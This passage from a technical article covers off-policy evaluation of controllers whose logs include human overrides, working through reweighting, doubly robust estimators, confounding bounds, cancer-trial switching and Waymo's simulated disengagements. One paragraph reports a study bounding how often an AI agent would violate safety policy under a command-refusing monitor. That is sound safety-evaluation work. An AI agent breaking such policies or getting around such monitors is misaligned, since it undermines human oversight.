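where $\pi(s')$ is the action the original controller would choose next. (Gottesman and colleagues also allow for discounting later gains, which short tasks don't need.) In the first round, the function learns about the last step before the end. In the next round, it learns about the step before that, and so on back to the start. The average of $\hat q$ over the starting situations, with the original controller choosing the first action, is the estimate of the unaided value.

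For the original robot example, in which the operator guides only first halves, two rounds are enough. The first round estimates that the robot completes 25% of second halves that begin in trouble and 95% of the others. This estimate can use both guided and unguided runs, since the robot does every second half by itself. The second round uses only unguided first halves, 40% of which end in trouble, so the estimated unaided completion rate is $0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.67$.

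Jiang and Xie use a simple case to show how much data this can save. The situation never changes, and the logging policy picks randomly between two actions. A moderate amount of data is enough to learn what each action does. But importance sampling needs exponentially more data as runs get longer, because it relies on runs in which every random choice happened to match the evaluated policy.

The saving depends on the log recording everything about the situation that affects what happens next. If it records a car's position and speed but not whether the road is wet, fitted Q-evaluation will treat steps on wet and dry roads as the same situation. The choice of functions to fit also matters. Jiang and Xie explain that a family of functions can include the true answer and still not be rich enough to learn it, because each round must also fit intermediate targets.

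$\hat q$ can also mislead because it gives an answer even where there is no data, such as when the software misreads a red light and the operator always takes over. Gottesman and colleagues look for such gaps by finding the logged steps whose removal would change the estimate most. If one of these steps leads to a situation where nobody ever took the action the evaluated policy would take, or a similar one, they conclude that the data can't be used to evaluate the policy. They show the other influential steps to experts, who judge whether each is typical or a recording error. In importance sampling, the check applies to whole runs instead of steps, since a single run with a huge weight can greatly change the estimate. An estimate can pass these checks and still be wrong, because a hidden cause that slightly affects thousands of steps wouldn't make any single step look suspicious.

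The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that logs separate autonomous segments, overridden segments, and segments resumed after control is handed back, and that they record what triggered each takeover. In its example, a robot misses a mug, a person at the controls corrects it, and the robot then finishes the task alone. The survey counts this run as assisted, although the last segment is autonomous.

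That last segment is still evidence about how well the robot finishes a task. But the operator created the situation it starts from, which is probably better than the one the robot would have reached, so pooling the segment with the rest repeats the error behind the 0.775 in the robot example.

One remedy is to weight situations instead of whole runs. In marginal importance sampling, which *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes, the weight of a logged situation and action is how often the evaluated policy would encounter them divided by how often they appear in the log. The robot alone would be in trouble at the halfway point in 40% of runs, but trouble appears in 25% of the logged runs, so second halves that begin in trouble get a weight of $0.40/0.25 = 1.6$. The others get $0.60/0.75 = 0.8$. Then

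$$0.25 \times 1.6 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.67.$$

The evaluator has used the second half of every run, guided or not, but can get the 40% figure only from unguided first halves.

In some logs, no method can make up for the missing unaided runs. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a task in which an agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. The evaluator doesn't know which corridor the agent ends up in if it simply carries on from the start, and this determines the agent's chance of a reward. Gates along the way put the agent in a known corridor. The logging policy often uses these gates, and its choices depend on which ones it has used before, whereas the policy under evaluation never uses one.

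After the agent has passed through a gate, the rest of the run holds no information about where it would have been otherwise. An override that brings a drifting car back to the middle of its lane removes information in a similar way. The best possible estimator needs 43 logged runs to get the right answer 90% of the time when runs have 4 steps, and 143,982 when they have 24. Seven fresh runs of the evaluated policy are enough at either length. The logged runs visit both corridors often, so an evaluator who checked only which situations the log covers would miss the problem. Jajoo designed the task to be a worst case, and real overrides probably erase less information, but the result shows that no method can be guaranteed to recover unaided performance from assisted runs in general.

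### Combining a prediction with the weights

Doubly robust estimators use a model's predictions for every run and then correct them using the runs left alone. Let $\hat v(h)$ be the model's prediction of the chance of unaided success after history $h$. If the operator decides once, at the start, the estimate is

$$\hat V_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\hat v(H_i) + W_i\bigl(Y_i - \hat v(H_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

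Suppose the model in the first constructed example correctly predicts 95% success on easy runs but wrongly predicts 50% on hard ones. Its predictions alone would give an estimate of 0.725. For the 100 hard runs that were not overridden, the model predicts 50 successes, but only 30 succeeded. Each of those runs has a weight of 5, so the shortfall of 20 lowers the estimate by 100 successes per 1,000 runs, to 0.625.

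If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average to zero within each kind of run, so multiplying them by the wrong weights doesn't bias the estimate. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right if either the model or the weights are right. If both are wrong, it is generally wrong too. For example, with the poor model above and weights that assume the operator takes over 60% of hard runs when the true figure is 80%, the estimate is 0.675.

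When the operator can step in at any time, the correction happens at every step:

$$\hat V_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\hat v(H_{i,1}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_{i,t}\bigl(\hat v(H_{i,t+1}) - \hat v(H_{i,t})\bigr)\Bigr],$$

with the actual outcome $Y_i$ in place of the prediction after the last step. Each term is the change in the prediction after one more step without an override. If the predictions are good, these changes are small and average out to zero, so the estimate varies less than plain importance sampling. But late steps still carry the full product of weights. Jiang and Xie note that doubly robust estimators need amounts of data that grow with run length in much the same way as importance sampling does.

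Comparing a doubly robust estimate with fitted Q-evaluation is a useful check, since a large gap means that at least one of them is wrong. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the two differed by 0.055 even with weights capped at 10, which exceeded the study's agreement threshold of 0.02. The gap fell to 0.007 with a measure of patient outcomes adjusted for confounding. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both estimates can be wrong together. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* points out that neither the weights nor the outcome model can correct for operator reasons that the log omits.

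### Estimating the override probabilities

The calculations so far take $g$ as known. That is realistic when software decides the overrides or somebody has randomised them, but when a human operator decides, $g$ has to be estimated from the log.

Banik and Hovakimyan propose a simple method for people who supervise the same task repeatedly. For each step $t$, the evaluator counts the runs in which the machine is in control and hasn't asked to hand over, and finds the share of them in which the operator overrides:

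$$\hat g_t = \frac{\text{runs with an override at step } t}{\text{runs in which one could have happened at step } t}.$$

Estimating the override probability from the step number alone captures changes over the course of a task, such as an operator paying more attention during a drone's descent, but not differences between situations. In the first constructed example, it gives every run, easy or hard, an override probability of 0.45. Each run left alone then gets a weight of $1/0.55 = 1.82$, and the estimate is $457.5 \times 1.82 / 1000 = 0.832$, the same as if the overridden runs were dropped. All runs of the same length get the same weight, so reweighting can't correct for the operator overriding hard runs more often.

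Banik and Hovakimyan recognise that people may intervene more readily when a machine nears its limits. They suggest using a flexible statistical model, such as a neural network, to estimate how the probability of intervention varies with the situation, but leave this to future work. Their simulated drone experiment supplies the operator's probabilities in advance, so it doesn't test either kind of estimate.

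They also suggest a version that updates during a run, where the new estimate is a weighted average of the previous one and whether an override has just happened. This could help a machine detect that its operator has stopped paying attention, which is the sort of use they intend. But it would produce bad weights, because in a run with no overrides every update pulls the estimate towards zero. If the true chance of an override is 5% at each of 100 steps, and the estimate starts at 5% and keeps 90% of its value at each update, the run gets a weight of about 1.6 instead of 169.

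Small errors in $g$ compound because the weight multiplies them across steps. An evaluator who puts the chance of an override at 4% per step when it is really 5% will calculate a weight of 59 instead of 169 after 100 steps, and the unnormalised estimate will be about a third of what it should be. Self-normalising removes an error that is the same for every run, but not one that is larger on hard runs than on easy ones. Correct weights average 1 over the whole log, counting the zeros, which provides a simple check. An average of 0.35 shows that the model of the operator is wrong, but an average of 1 doesn't show that it is right, since the state-independent weights in the example also average 1.

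A better model of the operator would predict each override from the recorded history, including recent progress, which *Q-OIL* found to differ before takeovers. The most important variables are those that affect both the override and the outcome. Being near the end of a shift might predict overrides very well, but if it is unrelated to how well the original controller would do, including it makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

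### Cancer trials whose patients switch treatment

Cancer researchers use the same kind of weights when control patients switch to the new drug after their disease has progressed. To find out what the drug adds, they need to know how long the control patients would have lived without it. They stop counting patients when they switch, which is called censoring, and give more weight to similar patients who haven't switched. These are called inverse probability of censoring weights.

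In *A cautionary tale*, Latimer, Dewdney and Campioni (2024) tested the method on a trial for which they had a good idea of the right answer. The trial compared panitumumab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, with supportive care alone, and 176 of the 232 patients in the control group switched to panitumumab. The unadjusted hazard ratio for survival was 0.97, meaning that the death rate was only 3% lower with the drug. With the weights, the ratio was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95).

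Other evidence suggested that the true figure was 0.76 or 0.77. It came from a trial of a similar drug, cetuximab, that did not allow switching, and from control patients in the panitumumab trial whose tumours had a mutation that stops the drug from working, so switching made no difference to them. This is an unusually good test because estimates of what would have happened normally can't be checked. But it is only one trial, the expected figures were public before the analysis, and one of the researchers worked for Amgen, which makes panitumumab.

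An important advantage was that doctors had collected detailed information up to the point at which the disease progressed, and about 95% of switches happened within a month of progression. Unrecorded changes therefore had little time to influence the decision to switch. To be equivalent, a robot's log would need to fully describe the situation just before each takeover.

The method worked poorly when Latimer and colleagues analyzed only patients without the mutation. Only 28 of the 119 control patients had not switched, and very few of those lived beyond four months. The weighted hazard ratio was 0.55, at the bottom of the expected range of 0.55 to 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.09. The largest weight was about 12% of the group's size, above the 10% at which earlier simulations had found substantial bias. When they added the control patients with the mutation, the hazard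 ratio rose to 0.65 and the confidence interval became much narrower.

Results can also depend heavily on how researchers model the decision to switch. In *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods*, Al Tawil, McGrath and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a trial of two lung cancer drugs in which 65 of the 138 control patients had switched. They used logistic regression to predict switching each month from variables such as tumour size, age and how long the disease had taken to progress. Patients whose disease hadn't progressed couldn't switch, so they kept a weight of 1.

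The unadjusted hazard ratio was 0.82. Excluding everyone who switched gave 0.70, while censoring them without weights gave 1.03, which would suggest that the new drug didn't help. The weighted estimate was 0.71, from one of eight versions of the switching model. Across all eight, a closely related measure ranged from 0.38 to 0.73, although the versions differed only in details such as which variables they included and whether the effects were linear. An earlier analysis of the same trial had reported 0.50. Al Tawil and colleagues warn that any single analysis could be an outlier. An evaluator who reweights logged runs should therefore try several plausible models of the operator and report the range of estimates.

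## Bounds when the operator's reasons were not recorded

In the first constructed example, counting all of the operator's runs as failures gave an estimate of 0.4575, and counting them all as successes gave 0.9075. If the log doesn't record difficulty and the evaluator knows nothing about how the operator chose which runs to take, the unaided value could lie anywhere between these two figures. In general, for an outcome that is either success or failure,

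$$(1-q)\,s \;\le\; V_0 \;\le\; (1-q)\,s + q.$$

The width of this range is $q$, the share of runs with an override, so collecting more runs of the same kind doesn't narrow it. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this type in 1990, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that they avoid strong assumptions but can be conservative.

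In shared control, these bounds can never show whether the overrides helped. The operator must have succeeded in somewhere between none and all of the overridden runs, so the assisted value (here 0.8625) always falls inside the range.

Mild assumptions about the operator reduce the upper limit. For example, if the evaluator assumes that the original controller would do no better in the overridden runs than in the others, the upper limit falls from 0.9075 to 0.832. This can help to show that a controller isn't ready to work alone, but not that it is ready, because the lower limit stays at 0.4575.

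Recording difficulty may also do little to narrow the range. If the operator takes over every hard run and 10% of the easy ones, the range is 0.4275 to 0.9775 without a record of difficulty, compared with the 0.475 to 0.975 found earlier with one.

The range is wider for longer runs because they are more likely to contain an override. With a 1% chance of an override at each of 100 steps, the range is 63 percentage points wide. With a 5% chance at each step, it covers nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1.

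Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with the roles reversed in *AGENT-RISK*. They had logs of an AI agent running unchecked and wanted to know how often it would break a safety policy if a monitor refused its riskiest commands and let it try again. For one version of the monitor, the log alone put the rate between 0.100 and 0.451, so it couldn't show whether the rate was within their approval limit of 0.25. When they ran the agent with the monitor in place, the rate was 0.165.

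### Limiting the influence of a hidden factor

Between assuming nothing about the operator and assuming sequential ignorability, an evaluator can put a limit on how much the operator's unrecorded reasons matter. Hongseok Namkoong and colleagues do this in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, by extending a model that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum devised for single decisions. Let $g(h,u)$ be the probability of an override given the recorded history $h$ and a hidden factor $u$. Their limit, $\Gamma$ (gamma), applies to the odds that the operator leaves the original controller in charge:

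$$\frac{\bigl(1-g(h,u)\bigr)/g(h,u)}{\bigl(1-g(h,u')\bigr)/g(h,u')} \;\le\; \Gamma \qquad \text{for every } h \text{ and any two values } u, u'.$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden factor has no influence and sequential ignorability holds. If $\Gamma = 2$, the hidden factor can at most double one run's odds of being left alone relative to another run with an identical record, for example by raising the chance from 50% to 67%.

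Even a $\Gamma$ close to 1 can matter, because the effect multiplies when the hidden factor influences every decision. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a toy example, adapted here to overrides. Each run succeeds if a hidden coin lands heads and fails if it lands tails, whatever anyone does, so the true unaided value is 0.5. At every step, the operator leaves the original controller in control with probability $\sqrt{\Gamma}/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ on heads and $1/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ on tails. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, these probabilities are 55% and 45%.

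After $T$ steps, a run with no override is $\Gamma^{T/2}$ times as likely to be heads as tails. Importance weights can't correct for this, because all the runs without an override have the same recorded history and so get the same weight. With unlimited data, the estimate is

$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{1 + \Gamma^{T/2}}.$$

| $\Gamma$ | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
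| 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

Neither the original controller nor the operator affects whether the task succeeds. Yet at $\Gamma = 1.5$ and 20 steps, the original controller appears to succeed 98% of the time, while an operator who controlled every step would appear, by the same method, to succeed 2% of the time.

The toy example has an extreme override rate. The operator overrides about half of all steps, so only about three runs in a million would get through 20 steps without an override, and an evaluator would run out of data before being misled. Suppose instead that the operator overrides 4% of steps on heads and 6% on tails, which again gives a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5. The estimate is then 0.60 after 20 steps but reaches 0.89 after 100. A log of 10,000 runs of 100 steps would contain about 95 without an override, which is enough to make the estimate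 fairly precise even though it is badly wrong.

The usual checks on the weights don't detect this. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that if an evaluator estimates the logging probabilities from the data and ignores the hidden factor, the weights still average 1 for any policy being evaluated. Comparing the estimated probabilities with how often each action occurs doesn't help either, because the evaluator derived the probabilities from those frequencies.

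Jeunen and London show how unrecorded reasons can mislead an estimate, using a choice between two items to recommend. One pleases 70% of all users, while the other pleases everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The system that produced the log usually gave each user the more suitable item, but the log doesn't record which group each user was in. If the groups are equal in size and the system chose wrongly 10% of the time, the niche item appears to please 90% of users, although recommending it to everyone would please only 50%. Even with two million simulated recommendations for each setting, the estimates ranked the wrong item higher unless the original choices were close to random. Similarly, if an operator leaves the original controller mostly the runs that suit it and the reasons aren't recorded, its results on those runs will overstate how well it would have done on all of them.

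### Bounds for one confounded decision

Because bias compounds so quickly, Namkoong and colleagues focus on cases where the hidden factor directly influences only one decision, at a known step. In their example, bank staff use their own judgement to screen new clients for fraud, and every later decision depends only on logged information. The equivalent in shared control would be a dispatcher who decides at the start whether to send a person or the robot, with logged rules triggering any later takeovers.

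The first constructed example has only one decision per run, which makes the bounds easy to calculate. By Bayes' rule, a limit on how much the odds of an override can vary is also a limit on how much the original controller's odds of success can differ between the overridden runs and the rest:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s} \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-r} \;\le\; \Gamma\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Here $s/(1-s)$ is 4.95. If the log doesn't record difficulty, putting the lowest and highest possible $r$ into $V_0 = (1-q)s + qr$ gives the following ranges.

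| $\Gamma$ | Lowest possible $r$ | Lowest unaided value | Highest unaided value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.778 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.681 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.331 | 0.606 | 0.899 |
| 36 | 0.121 | 0.512 | 0.905 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.4575 | 0.9075 |

If a regulator required an unaided value of at least 0.75, the lower limit would fall below that once $\Gamma$ passed 2.7. Namkoong and colleagues call the value of $\Gamma$ at which the bounds cross such a threshold the design sensitivity. An evaluator can use it to report how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion, without claiming to know how strong it is. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a cautious approach of acting only when the lower limit is above the required threshold.

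Whether 2.7 is reassuring depends on the operator. In the example, the odds of an override are 4 on hard runs and 1/9 on easy ones, so $\Gamma$ is 36. At that value, the range is almost as wide as it is with no assumptions. The range already includes the true value of 0.625 at $\Gamma = 8.3$, because difficulty doesn't fully determine the outcome. An operator with $\Gamma = 2$ who takes over 10% of easy runs would take over no more than about 18% of hard ones. Assuming a small $\Gamma$ therefore means assuming that the operator is poor at spotting trouble, which is hard to justify for a trained safety driver. An evaluator can learn less from a log that omits the reasons when the operator has better judgement.

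Dividing the weight of every success by $\Gamma$ is simpler but gives looser bounds than these. At $\Gamma = 2$, the lower limit is 0.416, which is lower than the limit obtained with no assumptions. This happens because the method allows the runs left alone to be misleading in ways that the log rules out.

Namkoong and colleagues instead fit a model to the outcomes of the runs in which the evaluated action occurred, penalising overprediction $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underprediction. The model then gives pessimistic predictions for the other runs from their recorded features. The constructed example has no recorded features, and the fit at $\Gamma = 2$ gives 0.712, as in the table.

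They tested the method on simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and giving them was better. In the simulated log, a hidden factor of strength $\Gamma = 5$ influenced the first decision, much as an unrecorded illness might influence a doctor in an emergency department. Their bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, whereas the simpler method did so only up to 1.75.

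A second simulation compared two policies for improving speech in children with autism who speak very little. The first started with a therapist's language programme and added a communication device for children who responded slowly, while the second used the device throughout. The second policy was better, but standard estimates favoured the first. Clinicians in the simulated log tended to give the device to children they expected to benefit, with $\Gamma = 2$. The lower bound at $\Gamma = 2$ showed that hidden confounding alone could explain the first policy's apparent advantage.

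Both tests are simulations with at most five decisions per run, and Namkoong and colleagues report that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten decisions. They recommend choosing $\Gamma$ with help from the people who make the decisions. For shared control, an evaluator could also check how strongly the recorded signs of trouble predict overrides. If a recorded sign multiplies the odds of an override by 10, it would be hard to argue that unrecorded signs have a much smaller effect.

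### When operators can step in at any time

Operators usually have many chances to intervene, and their hidden reasons may influence every decision. In that case, passing the single-decision test is necessary but not sufficient. Namkoong and colleagues did not solve this general case, because hidden influences at different steps multiply and make the worst case hard to compute.

Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, derived bounds for any number of decisions, with a separate limit on the hidden influence at each. The method covers fixed sequences of treatments, and "never override" is one of these. In ordinary reweighting, each step without an override multiplies a run's weight by $1/(1-g)$. Tan's formula replaces this with

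$$1 + \frac{g}{1-g}\,\lambda_t.$$

Suppose the original controller finished every run. The ratio $\lambda_t$ is the probability of a given outcome among runs the operator takes over at step $t$, divided by its probability among similar runs left alone at that step. With no hidden confounding, $\lambda_t$ is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual weight. Otherwise, the evaluator chooses a limit $\Lambda_t$ and lets $\lambda_t$ vary between $1/\Lambda_t$ and $\Lambda_t$.

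With a 5% chance of an override at each step and a limit of 2, a run that lasts 20 steps could have a weight from 1.7 to 7.4, compared with 2.8 normally. After 100 steps, the range is from 13 to about 22,000. The bounds on the unaided value are narrower than these ranges might suggest, because the ratios have to average 1, so they can't all be extreme in the same direction. According to Tan, some earlier methods for repeated decisions didn't enforce all such constraints, or assumed that the hidden factor stays the same over time.

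This approach builds on the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006 for single decisions. Its parameter $\Lambda$ limits the ratio between the odds of a decision when the hidden factor is known and the odds when it isn't. The operator in the first constructed example has a $\Gamma$ of 36 but a $\Lambda$ of 7.4, because $\Lambda$ compares each kind of run with the average run, while $\Gamma$ compares it with the opposite kind. An evaluator therefore can't take a plausible value for one model and use it in the other. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose $\Lambda$ from their prior beliefs about how much confounding there is.

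*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) extends the bounds to the effect of making a treatment somewhat more or less likely at each of several times. Its bounds are sharp, meaning the narrowest that the assumptions allow. In shared control, the corresponding effect would be that of the operator stepping in a little less often. This is easier to estimate from a log than the effect of having no operator, and it may be more useful to a company that plans to reduce supervision gradually.

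*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes only that the reward at each step lies within a known range, so analysts don't have to choose a limit on the confounding, a choice that is hard to defend. It computes a lower bound on a policy's value in the worst environment that could have produced the data. Bounds without a limit on the confounding tend to be wide, and Namkoong and colleagues considered an earlier set of such bounds too conservative for choosing between policies from logs alone.

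### Using other signals as proxies

A log that omits the operator's reason may still contain information about it. Suppose that in the first constructed example, two sensors each indicate whether a run is hard. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The operator sees the true difficulty and ignores the sensors.

If the evaluator reweights the runs using one sensor's readings as though they were the true difficulty, the estimate falls from 0.832 to 0.780. Using both sensors lowers it to 0.737. Some confounding remains because the sensors are sometimes wrong.

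There is a better way to use them. The evaluator gives each reading of the second sensor a score, $x$ for "easy" and $y$ for "hard", and chooses the scores so that the average score matches the original controller's success rate for each reading of the first sensor. In the runs left alone, when the first sensor reads "easy", the second agrees 76.8% of the time and the success rate is 91.6%. When the first reads "hard", the second reads "easy" 51.8% of the time and the success rate is 64.4%. So

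$$0.768\,x + 0.232\,y = 0.916, \qquad 0.518\,x + 0.482\,y = 0.644,$$

which gives $x = 1.17$ and $y = 0.08$. (These scores aren't probabilities, so $x$ can be above 1.) Over all 1,000 runs, the second sensor reads "easy" half the time, so the average score is $0.5 \times 1.17 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.625$. This is the correct unaided value, although the evaluator never learned which runs were hard.

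*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) extended this idea from single decisions to sequences. In its setting, the decision-maker sees the full state, but the log contains only partial observations. The method uses the previous and current observations as the two proxies for the hidden state, so the log of a long run already contains the necessary proxies.

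The method requires the two views to be related strongly enough for the equations to have a unique solution. If the second sensor's readings were independent of the first's, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and the evaluator couldn't solve for $x$ and $y$. The same problem arises over time if the hidden factor changes completely at every step, because the previous observation then holds no information about the current state. There must also be at least as many possible observations as hidden states, so a sensor with two readings isn't enough if runs come in three levels of difficulty.

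Even when a solution exists, it may be unstable. Tennenholtz and colleagues warn that the calculation can involve inverting large tables of estimated probabilities, which can produce large errors or require a lot of data. They reduce the problem by separating the recorded part of the situation from the hidden part, so the tables need only be as large as the number of hidden states. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies to learn a model of the rewards, but it still needs a similar invertibility condition and a proxy for the initial hidden state.

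This approach is hard to apply to a safety driver's reasons. A child about to step out from behind a van may be visible to the driver for a second and not appear in earlier sensor readings. Proxies look more promising for conditions that last, such as a wet road or a worn gripper.

### Recording what the operator intended

An operator's wish to take over is evidence about what the operator has noticed. *Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (2024) makes this point about treatment decisions in general, describing the treatment a person would naturally receive as a proxy for unmeasured confounders. This might suggest that operators should log their intentions.

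In ordinary operation, this adds nothing, because an operator who wants to take over normally does so, and the log already records that. Similarly, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes the treatment that a patient or doctor wants from the treatment the patient gets, but assumes they are the same unless an experiment imposes a different one.

The operator's intention to take over is useful to know when the original controller stays in charge despite the attempt. In a simulator, for example, the system could ignore a random 45 of the operator's 450 attempts. The original controller would succeed in about 17 of those runs, or 37%, which is the missing $r$. The evaluator could then calculate the unaided value without knowing why the operator wanted to intervene. Ignoring a safety driver on a public road is unacceptable, so "Randomising when to intervene"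 describes less drastic ways to introduce chance.

Bareinboim and colleagues include a similar form of randomisation in their work on policies that depend on an agent's initial intention. They aim to make better decisions, since what a person was about to do may reveal something the algorithm can't observe.

Intentions are harder to record over a long run. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that when an algorithm makes the decisions, people have little incentive to state or even think about what they would do themselves. Their answers may also become less reliable if the algorithm keeps contradicting them. Trials that randomise treatment repeatedly don't usually record such intentions. Laurendeau and colleagues' main example, a trial with 630 back pain patients, didn't record what the physicians would have recommended.

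Their solution is to let the person make real decisions up to some point and then hand over to the algorithm permanently. The person's actions reveal their intentions until the handover, and nobody needs to ask about those intentions afterwards. The same reasoning helps in estimating the unaided value. Once the system has ignored an operator's first attempt to take over, the original controller finishes the run alone, so the evaluator needs only one sincere attempt per run. But operators who learn that the system sometimes ignores them may start to act differently.

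Another option is to record the operator's assessment instead of the intended action. If the operator in the constructed example marked every run as easy or hard before deciding what to do, the log would contain the missing confounder, and ordinary reweighting would work. The operator also has to rate the runs left alone, because those are the ones that get reweighted. The reweighting assumes that the rating captures everything that both influenced the decision and predicts the outcome. A rating made after a takeover is less trustworthy, because the operator may want to justify the takeover.

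For AI agents that draft work for human approval, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a log format with a flag that shows whether the reviewer refined how the agent expressed a decision or substituted a different decision. Suppose a log of 1,000 runs contains 450 overrides, 150 of them marked as refinements. If the evaluator assumes that the refinements made no difference to the outcome, the actual results of those runs can be used as the results the agent would have achieved alone, and the width of the no-assumption range falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The assumption could easily fail, since a reviewer who corrects one figure in an otherwise sound report may regard the change as a refinement, even if the report would have been useless without the correction.

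## Simulating or re-running the part that was overridden

Reweighting uses other runs to estimate $r$, the share of overridden runs in which the original controller would have succeeded, and bounds give a range for $r$. An evaluator needs neither method if they can return each overridden run to the moment of takeover and leave the original controller in charge.

A counterfactual rollout continues a run from the point of takeover without the operator's intervention, either in simulation or by repeating the run for real. The operator's reasons for taking over don't matter, because the evaluator replays every run the operator took over. The method also doesn't need overlap, meaning comparable cases where the operator didn't intervene. For example, a simulator can let a car drive on after misreading a red light, even if a safety driver would always brake there. However, a simulated estimate is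 only as accurate as the simulator.

### How a rollout works

The evaluator first restores the state at the moment of override. For a Waymo test car, Schwall and colleagues give the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the operator disengaged the software, together with the recorded sensor data.

The next step is to run the original controller from there. Schwall and colleagues used the software version that was in the car at the time. The developers of the latest version had already learned from these disengagements, so it would probably have done better on them than on new ones. New software is also a different controller, so replaying old overrides with it estimates that controller's unaided value rather than the original's.

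A simulation also has to account for how other people would respond to the controller. In an open-loop replay, everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording, whereas in a closed-loop simulation they react to the simulated car. Open-loop replay takes less work and uses real behaviour, but it stops making sense once the simulated car leaves the real car's path.

Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Collisions*, call this pose divergence. In their example, a test car has right of way, but its safety driver takes over and yields, so another car goes first. In the replay, the software drives the test car on without yielding. The other car still sets off as it did in the recording, and the two collide. A real driver might have seen that the test car wasn't stopping and waited.

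Schwall and colleagues first run an open-loop replay and check whether the simulated Waymo car ever overlaps with another road user's recorded path. If it does, they replace that path with one generated by a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and check again.

The first pass can also miss a collision. Suppose an operator brakes hard, and a cyclist notices and stops. In the replay, the software keeps driving, but the cyclist still stops as recorded. Their paths don't overlap, so nobody models what the cyclist would have done if the operator hadn't braked.

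The last step is to score the result. For each simulated contact, Schwall and colleagues estimated the likely severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle. They counted only the first impact and did not simulate any further collisions it might cause.

The length of the rollout also affects what the score measures. Waymo simulates only a few seconds after each disengagement, which is long enough to find an imminent collision. But a car that would have stopped safely and blocked the lane for ten minutes is scored as having had no contact. To estimate how many trips the software would complete, the evaluator would have to simulate each trip to its end, giving errors in the simulated traffic much longer to build up.

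### Waymo's 2020 study

Waymo's study covers a period when the company was expanding its driverless service in the suburbs east of Phoenix, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. The 6.1 million miles with operators were driven in 2019, and the 65,000 driverless miles were driven from January 2019 to September 2020. Schwall and colleagues left out driving with operators from 2020 because the pandemic had made traffic unusual.

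The cars were involved in 20 real contacts, and simulation added another 27. Two of the real contacts happened after the operator had disengaged the software, and simulation suggested they would have been somewhat worse if the software had stayed engaged. Schwall and colleagues used the simulated outcome for these two, so their totals are 18 real and 29 simulated contacts.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
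|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as when one car turns across another | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The column of real contacts is mostly rear-end collisions, while the column of simulated ones is mostly angled collisions and sideswipes. This is because an operator can brake for a car that pulls out of a side street but can do little about one approaching from behind. An evaluator who looked only at real contacts would misjudge which situations the software handled badly.

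Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated. Schwall and colleagues did not expect any of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, but they caution that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to say much about how often such injuries would occur.

Some of the simulated contacts depend on an assumption about how another person would have reacted. In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the road at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted. This assumption is plausible, but if the driver had swerved in time, even late, there would have been one fewer contact among the eight most severe.

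Schwall and colleagues simulated a single response to each situation from the other road users they modelled. They acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some disengagements with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision if another driver had been distracted at the wrong moment. They suggest that assigning probabilities to a range of responses could improve the method.

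The study's own 65,000 driverless miles are too few to test its estimates. They include one contact, a rate of about 15 per million miles, compared with about 7.5 per million for the supervised miles once the simulated contacts are included. But one contact in that distance is compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 86 per million.

### Comparing the estimates with later driverless driving

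Waymo has since driven much further without anyone in the driver's seat. On 24 September 2026, the company reported a total of 271.3 million miles through the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix.

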